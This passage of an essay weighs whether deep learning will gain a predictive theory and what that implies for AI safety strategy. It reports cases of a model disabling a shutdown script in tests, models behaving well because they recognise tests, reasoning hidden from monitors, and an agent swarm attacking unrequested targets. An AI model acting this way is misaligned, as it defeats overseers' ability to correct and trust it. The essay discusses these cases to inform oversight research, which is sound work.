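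An opponent replied that people have repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to end economic growth. Anyone who had ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of 2 to 3 percent a year. Yudkowsky's examples were nuclear weapons, powered flight and the Internet, which earlier cases gave little reason to expect. Both chose examples whose outcomes they already knew. A dated record of long-range forecasts made by different methods would be much better evidence.

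Neither group of precedents for deep learning fully meets Yudkowsky's condition. When the forecast is about explaining a model's mechanisms, deep learning differs more from the steam engine and the airplane than they differ from each other, because no designer placed its working parts. The difference is smaller when the forecast is about a theory of training. Economics, ecology and neuroscience also differ from one another, but deep learning's complete records set it apart from all three. Neither group contains a dozen well-documented cases.

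Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, would call arguments from such groups analogies. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can rest on a few cases and weaker similarities. He had noticed people using "outside view" for trends, expert opinion, gut feelings and the sense that an idea sounded too strange to be true. The label gave all of these some of the credibility of reference class forecasting, which has evidence behind it. He advises dropping the phrase and naming the method used. One reviewer of the post thought a ban went too far and that asking people to be more specific would be enough. Kokotajlo called that sensible but still preferred his own proposal.

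He also objects to forecasters who mix several methods using weights chosen by intuition. This objection applies to combining engines and ecosystems as reference classes, because nobody has measured how relevant each is to deep learning. Writing the weights down lets other people see which ones the forecast depends on, though it doesn't make the weights accurate.

### A worked forecast

All the rates and weights in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 60 percent of devices that worked without a predictive theory acquired one within the next 30 years, and that 15 percent of complex-systems fields did. If w is the weight on artifacts, the chance that deep learning acquires a theory within 30 years is

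P = 0.60w + 0.15(1 − w)

With equal weights, this is 0.30 + 0.075, or 37.5 percent.

Evidence about deep learning changes the weights on the two classes. Suppose the results on training dynamics are four times as likely if deep learning is developing like an artifact as if it is developing like a complex-systems science. Even odds then become 4 to 1, which raises the weight on artifacts from one half to 0.8. The forecast for a theory of training is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.15), or 51 percent. For mechanisms, suppose the evidence favours the complex-systems sciences by 2 to 1. The weight on artifacts then falls from one half to one third, and the forecast is (1/3 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.15), or 30 percent.

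The table repeats the calculation for other strengths of evidence. The last column gives the results if only 40 percent of devices acquired a theory in time.

| Evidence favours | Weight on artifacts | Forecast if the artifact rate is 60% | Forecast if the artifact rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex systems, 4 to 1 | 0.20 | 24% | 20% |
| Complex systems, 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 30% | 23% |
| Neither | 0.50 | 37.5% | 27.5% |
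| Artifacts, 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 45% | 32% |
| Artifacts, 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 51% | 35% |

Shifting ten points of weight from one class to the other changes the forecast by only 4.5 points when the artifact rate is 60 percent. The base rates can matter more. Lowering the artifact rate from 60 to 40 percent cuts the forecast for training by 16 points, while discarding all the evidence about training would cut it by 13.5. People who argue about which class deep learning resembles more might therefore learn more by finding out how often theories were developed in each class.

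The forecasts of 51 and 30 percent are for different outcomes, so averaging them isn't useful. On these forecasts, a plan that needs both a theory of training and a theory of mechanisms has at most a 30 percent chance of working, and only about 15 percent if the two outcomes are independent.

Forecasting assurance about rare failures requires separate base rates. Results so far barely favour either class on this target, so the weights would stay nearly equal. But the 60 percent base rate for engineered artifacts covers theories of properties like an engine's efficiency, so the combined figure of 37.5 percent doesn't apply here. A forecaster would have to count how many devices acquired a theory that predicted their rarest failures, and the history of boilers suggests that this share is below 60 percent.

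The time deep learning has gone without a theory is also evidence about which class it belongs to. If theories arrive at a steady rate within each class, about 63 percent of the devices and 92 percent of the fields would still have none after 15 years. Fifteen years without a theory of deep learning would therefore lower the weight on artifacts from 50 percent to about 41 percent. This change is small, which explains why neither side feels much pressure to abandon its position.

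The calculation treats the weights as the chances that deep learning belongs wholly to one class or wholly to the other. Three independent pieces of evidence, each favouring artifacts by 4 to 1, would make the odds 64 to 1 and the forecast 59 percent, almost the pure artifact rate. That would overstate the case for artifacts if deep learning is really a mixture of the two. In a 2011 machine learning study, Monteith and colleagues reported that averaging models as if exactly one were correct did worse in tests than allowing for combinations of them. Forecasting each target separately reduces the problem, because a single target is less of a mixture than the whole field.

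### Counting the failures

A base rate like 60 percent should come from a count of cases. With only a few cases, the raw share of successes is a poor estimate, since five successes in five cases would make failure seem impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to moderate such estimates. His rule of succession assumes that, before any cases come in, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

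(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A little calculus confirms the rule for five successes in five cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵, so each possible rate gets a weight of p⁵. The weighted average of p is the integral of p⁶ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p⁵ over the same range, which is 1/7 divided by 1/6, or 6/7.

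Laplace's rule, which corrects for small samples, would give the next machine after LeCun's five a 6/7 chance, or 86 percent, of acquiring a theory. But LeCun listed only machines that had acquired one, and the rule doesn't correct for that selection. If he left out five that never did, the record is five successes in ten cases and the chance falls to 6/12, or 50 percent. If he left out fifteen, it falls to 6/22, or about 27 percent.

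In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open mathematical problems, written by one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. Someone who saw only the papers and applied Laplace's rule would give the model a 99.7 percent chance of succeeding on the next problem. Including the failures lowers this to 9.3 percent. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a success rate of 45 percent, so even a complete count may not predict the success rate on other problems.

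### Common errors

Someone who chooses a class for its conclusion will often change the class when its record doesn't support that conclusion. They might cite thermodynamics as a precedent and then, on learning that it took more than a century, count only technologies invented since 1900 as comparable. There may be good reasons to exclude older machines, but a forecaster should give them before counting cases. It also helps to imagine that the class had the opposite record, for example by asking whether an optimist would still consider engines the natural comparison if they had never acquired a theory.

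Classes with a single case usually have long descriptions. For example, deep learning is the only member of the class of machines that learn from human writing, answer in plain language and run on hardware that records every step. The class fits deep learning very well but has no past cases to forecast from. For such a class, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which is just its starting assumption. One success raises the estimate to two thirds, and one failure lowers it to one third. A single precedent such as the steam engine should therefore move a forecast modestly, though people often write as if it were decisive.

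The outcome being forecast can also change partway through an argument. LeCun's list concerns whether a theory ever arrived. If the question becomes whether one arrived within 30 years, the steam engine counts as a failure, because Carnot's book came 112 years after Newcomen's engine. Even if the other four machines met that deadline, Laplace's rule would give 5/7, or 71 percent, instead of 86 percent.

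A shift in what the theory has to predict is harder to notice. Aerodynamics counts as a success because it predicts lift at ordinary angles, but forecasting a theory of how models behave in unfamiliar situations is more like expecting it to predict lift after a stall. OpenAI's papers raise the same problem. Leech and colleagues put full solutions at 63 percent of the 372, and counting only those lowers the model's success rate from about 9 percent to about 6. The usual sign of this error is that the forecaster can't say in one sentence what would count as failure.

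### Old problems and new proofs

The historical lags come from research done without AI, and some of those years were wasted. For example, hardly anyone read Carnot's book for a quarter of a century. Researchers who could ask an AI system to search the whole literature might have found it much sooner, so the lag for deep learning could be shorter.

The strongest evidence for this comes from mathematics. Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859 (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. A forecaster who used Laplace's rule and treated each of the previous 166 years as a failed attempt would have put the chance of a proof in 2026 at 1 in 168.

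Experts who followed AI closely had little more warning. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in January 2026 that models were at about the level of a contest problem, and his assessment was obsolete by May. The Riemann hypothesis was one of many such cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved within a few months.

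A theory of deep learning is a different kind of goal, however, because nobody has written down exactly what it must establish. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed it in a day. They were this fast partly because Lean's shared library already contained a precise statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Carnot had no such statement to prove. He had to realise for himself that an engine's maximum efficiency might depend only on two temperatures, because no colleague had posed that as a problem.

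The proof also arrived before anyone understood it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code with no accompanying paper, and that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of several AI models. He says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the 265-page draft still depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

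How much human understanding matters depends on what is being forecast. A computer-checked theorem limiting how often a model can fail would be valuable even if nobody could follow the proof, as long as people understood the statement and its assumptions. But a researcher who wants to design better experiments needs to understand the ideas behind the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. The alternative, he adds, is to leave the understanding to AI models as well. AI could therefore shorten the wait for correct predictions much more than the wait for explanations that people can use.

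### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can already do some research on neural networks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the results, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next, repeating this process for up to 48 hours.

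The best methods reduced all ten failures and mostly still worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents still made fast progress, and each cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. But they needed a score in order to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that rare or unknown failures may have no benchmark, and that failures that appear only over days of work will take much longer to study.

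The agents were also improving models rather than explaining them. Watt made the steam engine far more efficient without a theory of heat, and the agents likewise found effective methods without deriving why they worked. Some of their results may eventually help theorists, as measurements of engines helped Carnot. But if AI speeds up improvement more than explanation, models could change faster than people come to understand them.

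Explaining them requires researchers to choose promising questions, and AI systems have so far been weaker at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, then built a test from 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly higher. They estimated that other researchers would pick the higher-scoring proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, and most of the other models did about as well as chance.

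Researchers find these judgements hard too, and agreed with one another only about 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. The 77 percent figure comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. Fable 5 also reached 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

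A larger test suggests a more specific weakness, in choosing concrete approaches. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know who had written the work gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This is moderate evidence that those proposals were weaker, rather than better approaches that people had missed, though the experts might undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

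### Adjusting the lags

If AI speeds up only part of the research, the remaining part soon takes up most of the total time. Suppose a theory would take 30 years, with 20 spent on experiments and calculations and 10 on finding the right question and recognising a good answer. Making the experiments and calculations ten times faster cuts the total to 12 years, and making them a thousand times faster cuts it to just over 10. Historical lags therefore probably overestimate the time needed for problems with a clear score or a precise statement, such as predicting the exponents of scaling laws. They may be more accurate for problems where researchers don't yet know what to measure.

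Suppose AI doubled the pace of all research, so that the next 30 years contained 60 years' worth of work. If the chance of finding a theory stayed the same for each year's worth of work, the rate for artifacts would rise from 60 to 84 percent and the rate for complex systems from 15 to 28 percent. With the same weights as before, the forecast for training would rise from 51 to 73 percent and the forecast for mechanisms from 30 to about 47 percent. The rise for complex systems is more doubtful because some of those fields may have no compact theory to find, in which case faster research would only lead researchers to that conclusion sooner.

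AI may also shorten the time between new models. If it halves both the wait for a theory and the time each model stays in use, people will rely on as many generations of models before the theory arrives as they would have without the speedup.

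## What each grouping implies for safety work

The choice of reference class affects which research to fund, what evidence to require before a company releases a model, and how to oversee the model afterwards. If deep learning is developing like the steam engine, research on theory and mechanisms should eventually produce useful results, though perhaps only after dangerous models are already in use. If it is developing like economics or ecology, people will have to make models safe mostly by testing and monitoring them.

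### Amodei's race

The best-known case for urgency is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wanted an equivalent of an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive or gaps in a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training to fix any problems, and scan it again.

Amodei was optimistic because of recent progress. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In a separate experiment, one team secretly gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

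Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei asked other companies and academics to put more people on interpretability, and governments to make companies disclose their safety practices. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would let democracies slow down while interpretability caught up.

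By these dates, a mature scan would arrive at least three years after powerful AI, so even a two-year lead would not close the gap. Amodei still thought partial progress would help, since each advance makes more problems visible. In a footnote, he compared AI models to economies and the development of the human brain, which people also understand in principle but not in detail. He was therefore hoping for reliable diagnosis of AI models while also comparing them to complex systems.

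By December 2026 AI was roughly on his schedule, judging by its recent results in mathematics. Interpretability looks further behind. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks completely, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor its written reasoning may miss more. The team has also had to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems.

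Amodei has changed his mind about the pace of development. In 2025 he compared AI to a bus that people could steer but not stop. In September 2026 he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls a real reversal. Amodei's two reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

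### Goodfire's case for optimism

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, agrees that there is a race and thinks interpretability can win it. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers have complete access to networks and can experiment on them easily, unlike living things. It adds that hardly anyone has tried yet, estimating that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. If so, the field's limited success so far is weak evidence that the problem is too hard. Adding another 150 researchers would also be cheap, at $75 million a year if each is assumed to cost $500,000.

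Goodfire also argues that models contain structure people can recognise. For example, its researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. But biologists already had the tree of life, and extracting a concept they lacked, then confirming it by experiment, would be more convincing. In January 2026 Goodfire published work on a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which could become an example of this if other studies support it. The company has a commercial interest in optimism, but it concedes that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can explain.

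Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability during training as well. For example, a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate will get better at arithmetic but will also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to split each weight update into parts with recognisable meanings, then keep the parts that improve arithmetic without those that teach pirate speech. A language model could make these choices for every training example by following written principles.

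Using interpretability tools to train models conflicts with Amodei's plan to use interpretability as an independent test. If developers train a model with the same tools they later use to check it, a check that finds no problems may show only that the model has learned to pass it. Goodfire suggests training with tools that take few resources to run and testing with different, more thorough ones. But it acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, so a problem that one tool misses could be missed by the others too.

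### Medicine without mechanisms

If no theory arrives, developers will be like doctors who prescribe a drug without knowing how it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors used it successfully for decades before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Knowing the mechanism didn't reveal every danger. In the early 1980s researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, by comparing children who had the illness with those who didn't.

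Drug companies usually test a new treatment on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve it. AI developers can similarly release a model to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. If a model gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 100,000, a first stage of 300,000 conversations will very probably include at least one. But somebody also has to notice it, and if users report only one such reply in ten, the developer needs about 3 million conversations to be as likely to hear about the problem.

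Staged release is harder to apply to models than to drugs. Developers may update a model every few months, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. Many people also try to get around a model's safeguards, a problem that drugs like aspirin don't have. Staged release also works only if the early failures are survivable and the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible after it publishes the weights.

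Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies mostly on this kind of evidence. It concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment (goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend) that affects everything they do. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models.

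Several sources of evidence are much better than one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a hidden problem has a one in ten chance of escaping each of three tests. Its chance of escaping all three is one in a thousand if the tests fail independently, but could be close to one in ten if it escapes because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

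### Studying representations from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and making safety plans that assume it will fail. They would rather study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, than individual circuits. They favour an approach called representation engineering, which they report using to make models more honest and harder to trick.

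A common method starts by collecting a model's activations on two sets of prompts, such as obvious tests and ordinary requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, that should represent the model's recognition of a test. Researchers can weaken this by changing the activations h to

h′ = h − cv

where c sets the strength of the change. Suppose that at two neurons the activations average 3 and 1 on tests, and 1 and 1 on ordinary requests. Then v is (2, 0). With c equal to 1, activations of (2.5, 4) become (0.5, 4), so the change affects only the neuron that distinguished tests from ordinary requests.

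Anthropic used a direction like this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the direction, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method. The result supports the top-down approach, although researchers still need to check that the direction did not contain something that encourages bad behaviour.

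Representation engineering may also miss failures nobody has thought of, because researchers have to name a trait before they can find its direction. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that short explanations of a model omit edge cases, and a single direction for honesty could omit them too, because it is also a very short summary. Goodfire warns that if developers simply block a direction during training, the model will eventually find another way to learn the same thing. Representation engineering therefore can't provide assurance about rare failures. It is most useful as an extra measurement, because it can fail for different reasons than tests of outward behaviour.

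### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with clear results that stand in for the real goal. They try the simplest methods first and often aim to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

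One example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. Researchers gave it maths problems and told it that it would shut down partway through, but it could disable the shutdown script and sometimes did. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like an attempt at self-preservation. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They solved the problem by reading the model's reasoning and rewriting its instructions, without examining its neurons. This method will become less reliable if models write down less of their reasoning, as Lindsey fears they will.

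In a companion post, a Google DeepMind team says interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at complete or precise explanations. The team therefore prefers to establish whether a particular harmful action came from scheming or confusion, which requires evidence about only one incident, and doesn't try to prove that a model is safe. It also recommends monitoring models in use with probes, which take little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already calculated.

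Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Future models may differ greatly from today's, and Gao expects real understanding to carry over to them better than a collection of fixes.

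Gao's evidence is that explanations of small models have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour of one language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which had more than 1,500 channels at 64 per head. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, so it hasn't shown that existing models have such simple explanations. Gao's next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

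Gao also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room to measure progress. Someone who favours the complex-systems grouping could equally take it as a sign that complete explanations don't exist. One commenter under the post argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, but still wanted ambitious research to continue alongside other approaches. Another thought pragmatic methods would eventually stop working, because using a warning signal to correct a model also rewards it for hiding the signal.

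Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should keep doing curiosity-driven basic science. One of their critics pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, so a demand for results within ten years might have stopped them. The 2026 post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that researchers who have a score to improve tend to pursue it instead of understanding. By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should judge their work by the decisions and improvements it makes possible.

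Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026 moved another leading team towards the pragmatic side. This is modest evidence that a full theory of mechanisms is a long way off, since these researchers know the work well and had good reasons to want the ambitious goal to succeed. It is weaker evidence that no such theory exists, because both teams cited urgent present needs as a reason, and a team that wants results within 18 months would make the same choice even if a theory were certain to arrive in 30 years.

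### What someone liable would fund

Potts says that if his livelihood and reputation depended on correctly judging the risk of a particular model, he would pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing, with large and varied teams of people and AI systems trying to expose the model's weaknesses. He would base his near-term assessment mainly on that testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as models take on more important work and face more determined attackers. His decision to put testing first is more persuasive because he is an interpretability researcher and has reason to favour his own field.

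Recent experience at Anthropic supports this order. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company could check this by comparing its findings with the participants'. It is much harder to check whether a scan has detected most of a model's problems, because nobody can count the ones it missed.

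### Two strategies in two worlds

The table compares an emphasis on understanding with an emphasis on measurement under each grouping.

| Strategy | If deep learning develops like engineered artifacts | If it develops like the complex-systems sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Put most effort into theory and mechanisms, and expect them to make models safe | Understanding improves and may eventually support guarantees, but models released before then have weak protection | Researchers produce partial explanations, while developers lack the tests and monitoring they need |
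| Put most effort into testing, staged release and monitoring | Developers catch many failures now, but a useful theory arrives later than it could have | Developers catch many failures, and the rarest ones remain a danger |

Testing, staged release and monitoring are worth having whether deep learning belongs with engineered artifacts or with the complex-systems sciences. Boilers still needed inspections after steam engines got a theory, and a theory of deep learning could also leave rare failures unexplained. Rules that make companies disclose their safety practices are useful in both cases, because outsiders need to know what a company tested whether or not anyone understands the results. Releasing a dangerous model now and expecting a theory to make it safe later is a bad choice in either case, because even if a theory comes, it may come too late.

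The case for long-term research on mechanisms depends more on the grouping, but the research is cheap enough to fund under either. Over 30 years, the 150 extra researchers would cost $2.25 billion. Suppose they raised the chance of getting a useful theory in time by five percentage points if deep learning belongs with engineered artifacts, and by one point if it belongs with the complex-systems sciences. The spending would then pay off on average if the theory were worth more than $45 billion in the first case or $225 billion in the second. These figures are illustrative, but even the larger sum is plausible for a technology with hundreds of millions of users. Ending the research altogether, which goes further than Hendrycks and Hiscott propose, would make sense only for someone nearly certain of the complex-systems grouping.

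### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies have also begun to admit outside assessors, who can do useful work without waiting for a theory. A bank examiner can find hidden bad loans without a theory of the whole economy. Similarly, an assessor inside an AI company can check which tests the company ran, which failures it left out of its reports and whether its monitoring works. According to Ball, Amodei acknowledged the need for this in September 2026, writing that Anthropic's risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

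In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it would admit assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

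When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it asked for better evidence, including larger and more detailed surveys of how Anthropic's staff use AI (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Access to internal data later let METR measure more for itself. On 5 November, it found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That rate helps people judge how long they have to test each model or wait for a theory, and METR could estimate it without knowing how any of the models work.

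Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't fully check the estimate. But METR's staff have seen the redacted evidence, whereas no one outside Anthropic saw what was left out when the company alone decided what went into its reports.
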